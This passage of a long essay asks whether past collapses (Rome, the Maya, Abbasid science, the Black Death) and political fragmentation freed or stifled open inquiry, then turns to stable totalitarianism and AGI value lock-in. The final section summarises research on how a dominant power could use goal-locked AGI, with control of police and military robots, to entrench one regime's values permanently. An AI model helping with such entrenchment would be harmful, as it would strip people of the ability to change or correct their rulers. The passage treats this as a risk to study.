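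The most famous closure also happened where there had been no collapse, in the rich and powerful eastern empire. In 529 Justinian banned the teaching of philosophy at Athens, which ended the school that claimed to continue Plato's Academy. Seven philosophers left for the Persian court but disliked it and soon came home, under a peace treaty in which the Persian king secured their right to keep their beliefs. In Italy, the Gothic king Theodoric had earlier written to the Jews of Genoa that he could not command religion, because nobody can be made to believe against their will. Theodoric was not consistently tolerant, and in about 524 he executed the philosopher Boethius on suspicion of treason. Still, these cases give no reason to think that the collapsed half of the empire was the more intolerant one.

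The West lost access to books for centuries, but a few people saved a great deal. Boethius planned to translate all of Plato and Aristotle into Latin. He finished only some of the works on logic, and these were nearly all the Aristotle western Europe had until the twelfth century. Cassiodorus, the official who drafted Theodoric's letter to the Jews of Genoa, founded a monastery in southern Italy and told its monks to copy secular books as well as Christian ones.

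Monks did not preserve everything. In the seventh century a scribe at Bobbio, in northern Italy, reused the parchment of Cicero's *On the Republic* for a commentary on the Psalms, and most of what survives of Cicero's book comes from the traces underneath. Copying revived under Charlemagne and his successors. About 1,800 Latin manuscripts survive from before 800, and about 7,000 from the ninth century alone. Lucretius's poem setting out the ancient theory of atoms survived in a handful of ninth-century copies.

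Larger libraries existed outside Latin Christendom. The caliph's library in Córdoba reputedly held 400,000 books in 976. Harman notes in *Islam's Problematic Relationship With Science* that even a tenth of that would have been far more than the 690 books at Bobbio.

Greek learning survived partly because a rich neighbouring state, the Abbasid caliphate, had a practical use for it. After the Abbasid dynasty took power in 750, a wave of translation into Arabic began in Baghdad, and Greek science reached Córdoba through these translations. Chaney (2023), in *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, connects them with the growth of a secular civil service. Officials needed algebra and trigonometry for their work, scientific knowledge helped them win posts, and the habit of reasoning weakened their rivals, the conservative religious scholars.

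Greek learning returned to the West mainly in the twelfth century, when scholars such as Gerard of Cremona, working in Toledo, translated Arabic versions into Latin. Gerard finished translating Ptolemy's great work on astronomy in about 1175, seven hundred years after the last western emperor. Other works came directly from Byzantium, the surviving eastern empire, where scribes had kept copying them in Greek. Byzantium also lost books, including roughly half of the 280 or so that the patriarch Photius described reading in the ninth century. Ancient literature disappeared over many centuries as people stopped recopying books, and a good deal of it disappeared in places that had not collapsed.

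### The Classic Maya

The Maya cities of the southern lowlands, centred on what is now northern Guatemala, emptied between about 750 and 950. Estimates of the population loss vary widely, and some come close to 90%. Kings stopped raising the carved stones that recorded their births, wars and accessions. The last known stone with a date in the full Maya calendar, at Toniná in southern Mexico, is from 909. The forest grew back, and most of the region was still thinly populated when the Spanish arrived six centuries later.

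Maya writing survived the collapse of the southern cities because cities farther north, such as Chichén Itzá, still had scribes who wrote in bark-paper books. One surviving book, now in Dresden, has tables for predicting eclipses and the movements of Venus. Scribes copied it some centuries after the collapse, partly from older material, so Maya astronomy continued after the kings who had supported it were gone.

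Spanish priests did far more damage to Maya writing than the collapse had. In 1562 the friar Diego de Landa burned the books he found at Maní in Yucatán, and only four Maya books are known to survive today. Knowledge of the script died out during the colonial period. Landa had also written down what a Maya informant told him about the signs, and his notes helped the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov begin deciphering them in 1952.

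Freedom to dissent is impossible to trace here. The carved texts concern rulers and their gods, and no comparable texts survive from the people who farmed for those rulers. According to colonial accounts, the lords of Mayapán, a later northern city, governed jointly, but people with their own claims to defend wrote those accounts long afterwards.

### Islamic science and the sack of Baghdad

In 1258 a Mongol army under Hulagu took Baghdad, killed the caliph and much of the population, and wrecked the city's libraries. People often date the end of the golden age of Islamic science to that year. To test this idea, Chaney used modern library catalogues and historical biographical dictionaries to collect records of 31,888 authors who died between 800 and 1500. He estimates that this is about 40% of all authors who worked in the Islamic world in that period. He then calculated the share who had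 worked on science.

He also counted authors with posts in madrasas, colleges controlled by religious scholars that specialised in Islamic law. In the table, the East means Alexandria and everything east of it, and the West is mostly Spain and North Africa. The figures are sums of Chaney's estimates for each region.

| Authors who died in | Scientists, East | Madrasa posts, East | Scientists, West | Madrasa posts, West |
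|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–999 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 1000–1099 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 1100–1199 | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1200–1299 | 3.7% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 1300–1399 | 2.5% | 12.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 1400–1499 | 2.2% | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the East about half of the total fall had happened by the eleventh century, so the Mongols cannot have started it. Chaney blames the growing power of conservative religious scholars, who gained salaried posts as the secular civil service shrank. In 80 cities for which he could date the first madrasa, the share of scientists fell after it opened rather than before. Commentaries on earlier books also rose from under 10% of books before 1000 to over 30% in the fifteenth century. Huff similarly argues in *The Rise of Early Modern Science* (2017) that the madrasas kept the "foreign" sciences of the ancients out of the curriculum,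 although individual scholars still did important work in medicine, optics and astronomy.

Chaney's evidence is weaker on what happened later. His figures imply that the number of recorded scientists fell from roughly 160 among those who died in the thirteenth century to 75 among those who died in the fourteenth, the steepest fall in the series up to then. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which also struck the Middle East, both came before most of the fourteenth-century deaths. Chaney accepts that the Mongols may have made the decline worse. Madrasas themselves are also a poor explanation for the Western figures, because the share of scientists there collapsed in the fifteenth century, when hardly any recorded authors held madrasa posts. The collapse fits better with the rise in the share of Western authors who had religious titles, from 0.2% to 11%.

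Several historians of science, including George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes, doubt that there was a medieval decline and point to good work from the later period. Hulagu paid for an observatory at Maragha, in north-western Iran, a year after he sacked Baghdad. In the fourteenth century Ibn al-Shatir, the prayer timekeeper at the great mosque of Damascus, devised models of the planets very similar to some that Copernicus later used. These examples show that excellent astronomy continued but not how common it was, which Chaney's counts can show. The decline he finds appears in the historical Islamic dictionaries as well as in modern libraries, so it is hard to blame on Western neglect.

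Chaney also roughly measures dissent by the share of authors who followed interpretations of Islam that conservatives considered deviant. The share was 5.1% among authors who died in the ninth century, 2.7% in the twelfth and 0.3% in the thirteenth. But ninth-century rulers were not always tolerant. Between 833 and 851 the caliphs, who were patrons of science and allied with the more rationalist scholars, used force to try to break the conservatives. They imprisoned and flogged the jurist Ahmad ibn Hanbal for refusing to accept the official view of the Quran. The failure of this persecution greatly strengthened the conservatives.

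The eastern Islamic world is the best-documented case of a society becoming less open over a long period, and the change began without a collapse. In the eleventh century, when the share of scientists among its authors first fell, the region had cities, books, trade and more recorded authors than ever.

### The Black Death

The Black Death left Europe's political map broadly intact, as Oxbow Books points out in an essay on collapse. Kings, parliaments and the Church carried on. England's population did not recover until about 1600, but learning suffered no comparable setback. New universities opened at Kraków, Vienna and Heidelberg within forty years, and in 1379 Bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, partly to replace clergy who had died of plague.

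In western Europe the shortage of labour helped to end serfdom, despite resistance. In 1351 the English Parliament passed a law to hold wages at their old level, but employers evaded it. A major revolt in 1381 gave landlords another reason to be careful.

In Prussia, Poland and Bohemia the opposite happened. From the late fifteenth century, lords there tied peasants to the land and demanded more unpaid work. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour should lead to this, because landowners gain most from binding workers when free workers could demand high wages. The historian Robert Brenner thought the result depended on whether lords or peasants were already stronger, and that western villages were better organised to resist. The eastern change came over a century after the plague, and western demand for Polish grain encouraged it, so the plague is at most part of the explanation.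 But Brenner's argument helps to explain how similar losses of population could precede opposite results. Survivors of a future collapse might also become freer in some places and less free in others.

The plague years were also a disaster for Europe's Jews. Christians accused them of poisoning wells, although the pope and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier rejected the charge. In Basle the citizens forced their council to swear to burn the town's Jews, and about 600 people died in a wooden house built for the purpose. In Strasbourg the council tried to protect the Jews, so a mob led by butchers and tanners replaced it.

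In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth tested whether these pogroms predicted later anti-Semitism by comparing 325 German towns that had Jewish communities in both the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in towns with a plague-era pogrom as in towns without one. The Nazi Party's share of the 1928 vote was 1.5 times as high in the pogrom towns, and their residents wrote more letters to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The link remained after the researchers controlled for economic, geographical and political differences between the towns.

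The plague probably did not create this hatred, because mobs had already massacred Jews in parts of Germany in 1096, 1298 and 1336. Voigtländer and Voth treat the plague pogroms as a sign of where hatred was already strong enough for people to kill in a crisis. They found that such attitudes can last for six hundred years in small towns where few outsiders settled. In the Bavarian town of Deggendorf, people celebrated a 1337 massacre every year until 1968. The attitudes persisted less in cities that had long-distance trade or grew quickly after 1750. If contact with strangers wears down such hatreds, a collapse that cut trade and travel might preserve the worst attitudes of isolated communities as effectively as the best ones.

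### How long populations took to recover

A few famous collapses can mislead, so archaeologists have started to count the lesser-known ones too. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers 30,000 years in 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics. It uses radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to population, assuming that more people leave behind more charcoal, bone and seeds to date. It identifies 154 downturns, periods when the number of dates fell clearly below the long-run growth trend.

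The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500. In about a third, the population measure fell by more than half. Most downturns (86%) ended with the population still below its starting level, although 40% had regained at least nine-tenths of it. Populations often failed to recover fully because another downturn came first. By this standard, Greece's four-century recovery was slow but not extraordinary.

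Riris and colleagues also found populations that had suffered more frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. Farming societies had more downturns than most others, and the researchers suggest that repeated shocks taught people to cope. But part of the link may come from how they measured frequency. They divided the running count of downturns in a region by how long the downturns lasted, so shorter downturns score as more frequent, and they will usually be shallower too.

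These figures broadly support the claim that people recover from almost anything, but only for population size over a few centuries. They don't show what the survivors believed or whether they could say it, and most of the societies had no writing.

### Why the evidence is weak

Five cases are too few for statistics, and they are not independent. Greek texts that survived the fall of the Roman West passed through Baghdad before science there declined, and the same plague struck Europe and the Middle East. Scholars can also study only collapses that left texts or ruins, so the known ones may be unusually mild, at least in what they destroyed.

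The surviving records mostly come from people with power or education. Mycenaean tablets list what the palace owned, Maya stones praise kings, and Chaney's dictionaries include the scholars whom other scholars thought worth remembering. A peasant who escaped a palace's taxes after 1200 BC may have been better off, but archaeologists would see only a smaller house with cheaper pots. Records also tend to stop when they would be most useful. No records show how people treated someone who doubted the gods in the first three centuries after the Greek palaces fell.

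Mycenaean Greece and the Maya kingdoms were not known for open inquiry and may have had little of it to lose, and the later Roman Empire was already restricting it before the collapse. These cases therefore don't show what would happen if a society with free universities, a critical press and laws that protect dissenters collapsed. The Greek case is evidence only about whether such a society can arise after a collapse, and there it took about six centuries.

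Every collapse was also regional. The Greeks could adopt the Phoenician alphabet, Byzantine and Arab scribes kept Greek science in circulation, and northern Maya scribes continued to write. Without literate neighbours, the Greeks would have had to invent writing again, which people have done independently only a handful of times.

Modern libraries are harder to destroy than ancient ones, because a common textbook exists in hundreds of thousands of copies, while only a handful of copies of Lucretius survived. But much recent knowledge exists only on machines that need electricity and spare parts, and hard drives rarely last more than a decade or two. Mycenaean accounts survived on clay tablets because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay.

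No industrial society has collapsed in this sense, so there is no precedent for how one would recover. Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about fifteen years of 1945, but they had outside help and most of their skilled workers. The older collapses happened to farming societies. A ploughman who lost half his neighbours to the plague still knew how to grow food and had more land to grow it on. In rich countries today, only a few percent of workers farm, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and machinery that others make.

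## Whether political fragmentation frees inquiry

Most survivors of a modern collapse would be too busy finding food to do much philosophical work, but their descendants might end up freer than the citizens of the old order if the collapse replaced one empire with many independent states. Rival rulers compete for talented people, and a writer banned by one ruler can move to another's territory. The historian Edward Gibbon and the philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant all thought Europe had gained from its division. Koyama's *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* lists more than a dozen scholars who have made versions of the argument since 1925.

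### Why Rome never came back

The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), gives one of the most thorough versions. His argument runs as follows:

1. Rome's dominance was a freak. It ruled more than 80% of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20%.
2. Rome rose under conditions that never recurred. It lay at the edge of the older Near Eastern network of states, which had been slow to draw in the western Mediterranean. It also conscripted men on a scale that Europe did not see again until the French Revolution.
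3. Between the sixth and the nineteenth centuries there were seven occasions when someone might have built a similar empire. The candidates included Justinian, the Arabs, Charlemagne, the Mongols, the Habsburgs and Napoleon. Scheidel finds no small, plausible change to events that would have let any of them succeed.
4. In China, empire kept returning. Scheidel traces the difference to taxation, belief systems and the kind of conquerors who took over, and at a deeper level to geography, especially how exposed each region was to the Eurasian steppe and its mounted armies.
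5. Historians credit Europe's later economic breakthrough to its science, its institutions, its overseas trade or its constant wars. Scheidel argues that every one of these explanations works only if no single empire ruled the continent.

Scheidel mainly tries to explain economic growth, but he also thinks imperial monopolies kept the peace and tended to stifle dissent, according to Colavito's *Stanford Professor Says the Fall of Rome Was the Best Thing*.

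Even if Scheidel is right, division only made the breakthrough possible, and Europe could have stayed divided and poor. His comparison is also discouraging about collapse in general, because Europe is the exception. Large empires usually returned in East Asia, and often in India and the Middle East, so survivors in most places should expect a new empire sooner or later.

He also leaves open whether Europe would have done as well if Rome had never existed, since the empire left it a common religion and learned language. A review from the Cato Institute quotes him as saying that competition between states probably mattered even more than this shared culture.

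### A refuge in Rotterdam

The French Protestant philosopher Pierre Bayle escaped censorship by moving. In 1681 Louis XIV's government closed the Protestant academy at Sedan, where Bayle taught, and he left for Rotterdam in the Dutch Republic. The following year he published an attack on a Catholic history of Calvinism, and in 1683 the Paris hangman burned it. The French authorities could not reach Bayle, but they arrested his brother Jacob, a pastor, who died in prison in 1685.

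Bayle later wrote a defence of toleration that covered Jews, Muslims and heretics, and edited a journal that scholars read across Europe. French censors tried to keep out his *Dictionary* of 1697, but it became one of the most common books in French private libraries. Exile did not fully protect him. A fellow exile, the theologian Pierre Jurieu, accused him of undermining religion, and in 1693 Rotterdam's council took away his teaching post and salary, though he could still publish.

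A little arithmetic shows what division contributes. Suppose each ruler has a 10% chance of tolerating a given writer. Under one empire, the writer's chance of finding a tolerant ruler is 10%. Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms and three substantial republics in the Europe of his day, besides smaller states. If fifteen rulers decide independently, the chance that at least one is tolerant is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 79%

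Dividing the continent does not raise average tolerance, since on average one person in ten lives under a tolerant ruler either way. It benefits people who can move and readers who can get the books that exiles write. A French Protestant peasant gained much less from Rotterdam's tolerance than Bayle did.

The calculation fails if the rulers share a creed and decide alike. In 1414 the Czech preacher Jan Hus travelled to a church council at Constance with a promise of safe conduct from the German king, but the council had him burned the following year. Political division did protect some medieval dissenters when the powers were quarrelling. The English friar William of Ockham fled the papal court in 1328 and spent the rest of his life under a German emperor who was at odds with the pope. But until the Reformation, most of western Europe's many states enforced the verdicts of one church. Even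 afterwards, Catholic and Protestant rulers agreed about some heresies. The Spanish theologian Michael Servetus escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, and Protestant Geneva burned him six months later.

### Many states and one market for ideas

Mokyr, who thinks industrialisation needed a questioning scientific culture, accepts that political division alone cannot explain Europe's Enlightenment and industrial revolution. In a VoxEU column he points out that India and the Middle East were divided for much of their history, and Africa even more so, yet none of them had either. He argues that small states provide only small audiences. In 1769 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that it was not worth making his steam engine "for three counties only", but well worth making it for the whole world. Mokyr thinks the same was true of books on astronomy or medicine.

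Suppose a book costs *F* to write and print and earns *m* from each of *R* possible readers. If *n* equal states keep out one another's books, the book pays only when *mR*/*n* is greater than *F*. If one region splits into fifteen sealed states, a book therefore needs fifteen times as many potential readers to be worth writing. Europe avoided this problem because its scholars shared Latin and a Christian education, and by 1500 they largely ignored borders. Printing and better postal services later spread their work faster. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's *Dialogue* and confined him to his house, a Strasbourg publisher reissued it in 1635, and his last great book came out in Leiden in 1638.

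Galileo's career also shows that rulers who compete for talent may not protect dissent. In 1610 he left Padua, in the Venetian Republic, for a comfortable post at the Medici court in Florence. Venice had defied the pope only four years earlier. When Rome later summoned Galileo, the Medici let him go.

Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, judges a market for ideas by whether debate tends towards consensus, whether knowledge accumulates, and whether people can challenge any belief. Political fragmentation mostly helps with the last. A collapse would damage accumulation, because each generation would have to rediscover some of what the previous one knew. Survivors of a collapse today would have one advantage over post-Roman Europeans, because many could read English and had learned the same science at school, but that advantage would fade if trade and travel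 stopped for long.

*Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, in Engelsberg Ideas, finds the argument that political fragmentation frees inquiry a little less than satisfactory and notes that gunpowder, printing and the mariner's compass were all Chinese. Printing and gunpowder probably date from the Tang dynasty, when China was a single empire. An empire can evidently produce plenty of inventions, though invention is not the same as open inquiry. Mokyr himself thinks conservatives might have won if Europe's wars and politics had gone differently.

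### The Hundred Schools and the Qin

China's rival philosophers, later called the Hundred Schools, are the best evidence outside Europe that political division frees inquiry. In the centuries before 221 BC, scholars travelled between courts offering advice, and rulers paid to attract them. According to the historian Sima Qian, the king of Qi gave seventy-six scholars houses and high rank with no official duties, so that they could debate. The Confucian philosopher Mencius told the same king that killing a tyrant does not count as killing a king, then moved to other courts. The schools disagreed on many questions, including whether rulers should govern by moral example or by punishment.

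The kingdom of Qin benefited from this traffic. In 237 BC its king ordered foreign advisers to leave, but one of them, Li Si, persuaded him to cancel the order by listing what Qin owed to foreigners. Sixteen years later the king had conquered every rival and become First Emperor. In 213 BC Li Si, now his chief minister, proposed that people hand over privately owned copies of the classics and the writings of the Hundred Schools for burning, and that the state execute anyone who used the past to criticise the present. He exempted books on medicine, divination and farming. Because Qin had conquered the other kingdoms, Li Si's critics could no longer move to a rival court.

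The conquest was also bloody. In an Aeon essay, Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, puts the number of people the Qin killed to unify China at about 1.5 million (Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*). Ancient death tolls are unreliable, but the wars were undoubtedly enormous.

Two details of the Chinese case count against collapse as a remedy. Qin, the state that defeated its rivals, had some of the harshest laws, so competition among states did not favour the most open one. The Qin regime then collapsed within fifteen years, but the Hundred Schools did not return. The division that followed lasted only about four years, and the Han dynasty had reunited China by 202 BC. The Han repealed the ban on private books in 191 BC, but in 136 BC Emperor Wu reserved the official professorships for experts in the Confucian classics.

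### Free cities and famous people

Serafinelli and Tabellini (2017), in *Creativity over Time and Space*, tested a related idea. They matched 21,906 notable artists, scholars, scientists and business people born in Europe between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries to the cities where they were born and died. They then examined what happened when a city became a commune, gaining some self-government and limiting the power of its bishop, lord or king.

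Births of famous creative people rose by about 25% relative to the average in the century when a city became a commune, and rose further in the next. The increase was about 0.05 births per thousand inhabitants, or one more per century in a town of 20,000. The number of famous people who moved in almost doubled. Serafinelli and Tabellini note that communes often took in exiles from religious or political persecution. Neither a city's population nor its wages predicted creativity, although the wage data cover only 18 cities.

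A town might become both self-governing and creative for some other reason, such as a trade boom. To address this, Serafinelli and Tabellini used the share of other cities in the region that were communes, on the theory that a disputed succession or a weak overlord let self-rule spread across a region. This estimate was larger, at almost 50%. It is valid only if whatever spread self-rule across the region affected creativity only through city government, which is hard to be sure of, though they also controlled for regional waves of creativity.

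Fame is a loose measure of open inquiry. The list includes singers, sailors and managers, and it comes from an online database that probably favours the English-speaking world. The communes were oligarchies of merchants, bankers and landowners, and some persecuted heretics. The study also compares cities by how they governed themselves, whereas the argument from division concerns the number of independent states. The two can move in opposite directions, as when an expanding French empire brought more inclusive institutions to parts of Germany. Serafinelli and Tabellini cite research by Donges and colleagues, who found that German counties with more inclusive institutions as a result of French occupation after 1789 later produced more patents per person.

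Muslim Spain is a closer test of what happens when an empire breaks up. In the late tenth century al-Mansur, the strongman who ruled in the caliph's name, let religious scholars burn books on astronomy and logic from the great library at Córdoba. The caliphate fell apart in civil war and ended in 1031, leaving a few dozen small kingdoms. Said al-Andalusi, a judge in Toledo, wrote in 1068 that cheap sales had scattered the surviving books across the country and that learning had revived under the new rulers.

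Chaney's counts of Islamic authors fit his argument only loosely. In the western Islamic world, the share of scientists rose slightly in the eleventh century and fell in the twelfth, after a North African dynasty had annexed the Spanish kingdoms. The changes are small, and the figures include North Africa. In the East, the share was already falling by the eleventh century, even though the Abbasid empire had also broken into rival states. Conservative scholars were gaining power in many of those states at once, so moving between them helped less.

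### Who gains when states fall

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) makes the broader claim that collapse has often been good for ordinary people. He uses "Goliaths" for states in which a few people dominate the rest by violence. According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, these states grow from resources that rulers can seize, weapons they can monopolise, and "caged land", which people cannot easily leave. Kemp collected data on more than 300 states and concluded that rising inequality weakens them until a drought, plague or invasion brings them down.

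Kemp's evidence on who gains from collapse comes largely from skeletons. In Mycenaean Greece, kings were about 6 centimetres taller than peasants, and men's heights rose across the eastern Mediterranean after the palaces fell. By the end of the western Roman Empire, people were 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier growth had continued, and they grew taller again after the empire fell. Kemp credits lighter taxes, a more varied diet, less crowding and, where many had died, better wages for the survivors. He also cites Somalia, where maternal mortality fell by 30% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after the state collapsed in 1991, and most indicators improved faster than in its stable neighbours.

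Reviewers of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) have mostly praised its ambition but doubted parts of its argument. The Irish Times calls it "occasionally just a little too sure of itself" and finds its remedies vague. Ted Trainer (2026), in Resilience, complains that it names no way forward. Smaje (2026), in *Remember David*, thinks Kemp idealises hunter-gatherers and overstates the role of taxable grain in creating states, since states have also lived off land and head taxes. He also objects that Kemp treats kings as mere robbers, when they also rule through beliefs that make their power seem legitimate.

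Smaje's last objection matters most for open inquiry. Beliefs outlive the rulers who profit from them, so people may not be free to question things after those rulers fall, as they would be if the rulers had been only robbers. After Rome fell, bishops enforced orthodoxy in kingdoms whose tax systems had largely decayed. People's height is also a poor guide to their freedom. Somalis may have been better fed without a government, but for several years the Committee to Protect Journalists ranked Somalia worst in the world for letting the killers of journalists go free.

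Kemp does not recommend collapse. He points out that Goliaths usually came back, with better-organised bureaucracies. He also expects a collapse today to be far worse than earlier ones because nuclear weapons exist and people now depend on one global system.

### The wait and the wars

If Rome's fall freed inquiry in Europe, it took about a thousand years to do so. Other break-ups worked faster:

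| Empire that broke up | What followed | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Western Chou, 771 BC | Confucius and the rival schools | 250 years |
| Western Rome, 476 | A Europe-wide community of scholars by 1500 | 1,000 years |
| Charlemagne's empire, 888 | Self-governing cities in northern Italy | 200 years |
| Caliphate of Córdoba, 1031 | Rival courts that supported science | Less than 40 years |

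These are four chosen cases, and the outcomes differ in importance. Still, the fastest revival came in Spain, where the cities, schools and many of the books survived the break-up. Western Europe after Rome had to rebuild its towns and recover much of its learning from abroad. This suggests political division helps people who already have ideas to debate, and the more a collapse destroys, the longer the benefit takes.

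Someone who cares about the next million years might accept a thousand-year wait for open inquiry to return, as long as it did return. Medieval kings lacked the police and records to stamp out every heresy, but survivors of a modern collapse might inherit cameras and computers that would make this easier.

Political division also causes wars. Mokyr acknowledges that it did great harm through warfare and failed coordination, though he reports a consensus that the benefits eventually outweighed the harm. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands. In 1672, nine years before Bayle took refuge in the Dutch Republic, Louis XIV's army overran much of the country, and the Dutch stopped it only by flooding their own countryside. War can also cut scientists off from enemy research, as it did after 1914. Empires fight too, and Kemp notes that Rome was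 at war more than 90% of the time between 410 and 101 BC, but a successful empire eventually has no neighbours left to fight. Nuclear-armed rivals could do far more damage than Louis XIV did.

### Division without collapse

Independent jurisdictions can form without a collapse. Serafinelli and Tabellini trace many communes to the power vacuum after Charlemagne's empire collapsed, but lords in the Netherlands freely granted their towns privileges, and English kings delegated tax collection and administration to their towns. The Dutch Republic broke away from a Habsburg empire that remained the strongest power in Europe, though this took eighty years of intermittent war.

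The modern world already has nearly 200 states. When Germany dismissed its Jewish scientists in 1933, many found work in Britain and the United States without an empire having to collapse first. Mokyr judges that the world is not much closer to unification than it was in 1600. A collapse would therefore add little useful division, and it could destroy some of the countries that now take in exiles. The argument that collapse brings freedom would be strongest if a single government ruled the world.

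Exile protects dissenters less than the number of states implies. Bayle could go into exile without a visa, but many people who tried to leave Germany in the 1930s could not get one. Governments can also pursue their critics abroad. The Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi moved to the United States in 2017 to write freely, and the following year Saudi agents killed him in their country's consulate in Istanbul. Easier asylum and better protection for exiles would give dissenters more places to go without anyone living through the fall of a state.

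## The argument that lasting stasis is the main danger

Exile helps a dissenter only while some country lies beyond the regime's reach. People who think stasis is the main danger fear a world with no such country left, or one where nobody has dissenting thoughts. Unlike the downturns that Riris and colleagues counted, permanent stasis would allow no recovery, so even a small chance of it might matter more than a large chance of collapse. But every regime so far either has ended or is still young, so people who hold this view have to explain how one could last.

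### Societies that prevent new ideas

In *The Evolution of Culture*, the physicist David Deutsch (2023) says that most long-lived societies in history changed too little for their members to notice. He wrote the essay in 1994 and reworked it for his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

Deutsch thinks such stasis needs explaining. An idea that lasts must survive two kinds of selection. Its holders must behave in ways that pass it on, and it must then compete inside each new holder's mind, where people can criticise and drop it without ever acting on it. Because ideas have so many chances to change, a society can stay the same for centuries only if it copies them with extraordinary accuracy.

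Punishing dissenters cannot keep a society static, because an idea that people prefer is very hard to stamp out once somebody has had it. Deutsch therefore regards inquisitors and secret police as secondary to the customs that disable children's creativity, which would otherwise produce new ideas. He suspects that coercing children does the damage, though he says his argument doesn't depend on that. Nobody has to plan this, because customs that leave people unable to question them are copied more faithfully than other customs and so last longer.

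Static societies do pass on true and useful knowledge, but as ritual and taboo. Suppose people know that a certain fruit is poisonous. Those who understand why may use it to poison their enemies, or find that a small dose works as a medicine, and each new use changes the society a little. A taboo on eating the fruit saves the same lives but doesn't lead people to new uses.

Deutsch's account is much gloomier than Mill's. Mill put his hope in lenient periods, but a lenient ruler would make little difference in the kind of society Deutsch describes, because hardly anyone there would have a forbidden thought to express.

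The essay offers no measurements, and its strongest claim, that no society before the modern West changed fast enough for people to notice, goes too far. Romans who lived through the fourth century saw their government abandon its gods. Deutsch does accept that earlier open societies existed, and claims only that none of them lasted. *The Beginning of Infinity*, Times Higher Education's review of his book, describes his contrast between Athens, where criticism flourished, and Sparta, which suppressed change.

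He also thinks that preventing new ideas leaves a society more exposed to the outside forces that usually destroy it in the end. A static society that covered the whole world would have no conquerors to fear, but a drought or a new disease could still bring it down.

### Whether a totalitarian state could last

The economist Bryan Caplan considered the worst version of this possibility in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts posted on his blog, Bet On It, under the title "What the Future Holds", he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's lasted twelve years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet and Chinese regimes killed far fewer people after Stalin and Mao died. If these outcomes were accidental, later rulers could learn from them.

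Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian states. A totalitarian state that competes with free ones has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, or it will fall dangerously far behind. But some of them will lose faith in the system as a result. Alexander Yakovlev, who spent a year at Columbia University in the late 1950s, later became a chief architect of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, which ended in the collapse of the Soviet Union.

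North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, yet he has ruled much as his father and grandfather did. His country has fallen very far behind South Korea, but the regime has survived with help from China and, later, with nuclear weapons. Caplan himself observes, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, that communist states gave people poor incentives to make consumer goods but good ones to run armies, border guards and secret police. Strength in those areas can evidently keep a regime in power even when it does most other things badly.

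He worries most about technology that would solve the succession problem and about any movement towards world government, which would remove the free rivals. Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* reprints his example of a ruling party that could use genetic tests to exclude people with a tendency towards critical thinking, or breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. Such tests would be crude for a long time, because a great many genes each have a tiny influence on political attitudes.

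In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He fears that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes will become the excuse for creating it. He also says he has never lost a night's sleep over the idea.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%. A totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself indefinitely. No totalitarian regime has come close to dominating much of the world. In the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments, but these were not one bloc, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought each other on their border in 1969. Caplan offers his estimate as a guess, and 80,000 Hours calls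 its own calculation highly simplified.

### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome was once notably uncertain but far fewer outcomes now have more than a trivial probability. This can happen without a tyrant. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

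Global value lock-in occurs when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside it.

MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He decides against defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because a ruler who could change course but never wants to would fix the future just as firmly. *What is lock-in?* describes a narrower test that Riedel had proposed earlier, under which lock-in is a world with a single AI decision-maker at the top whose values never change.

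The broader definition allows for lock-in without value stasis. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's government might change many times afterwards, but who won could still have determined a great deal about the very long run. The drawback is that it would be hard to tell when such a lock-in had happened, because it is a change in the odds of distant events.

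### What could stop values from changing

Values have changed in the past partly because rulers died, could not choose what their successors believed, and could not build institutions that stayed loyal to them. Rivals, inventions and natural disasters also upset their plans. MacAskill argues that AGI could end nearly all of these sources of change within decades, and describes several ways this might happen.

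Institutions run by AI are the most direct route to lasting stasis. A dominant power could train an AGI to understand a constitution, make enforcing it the AGI's goal, give the AGI control of police and military robots, and store copies of it in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could restart the original to check that they still had the same goals. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines. All of this requires engineers who can give an AI exactly the goals they intend. If they failed, the constitution might not last, or a garbled version of it might last for ever.

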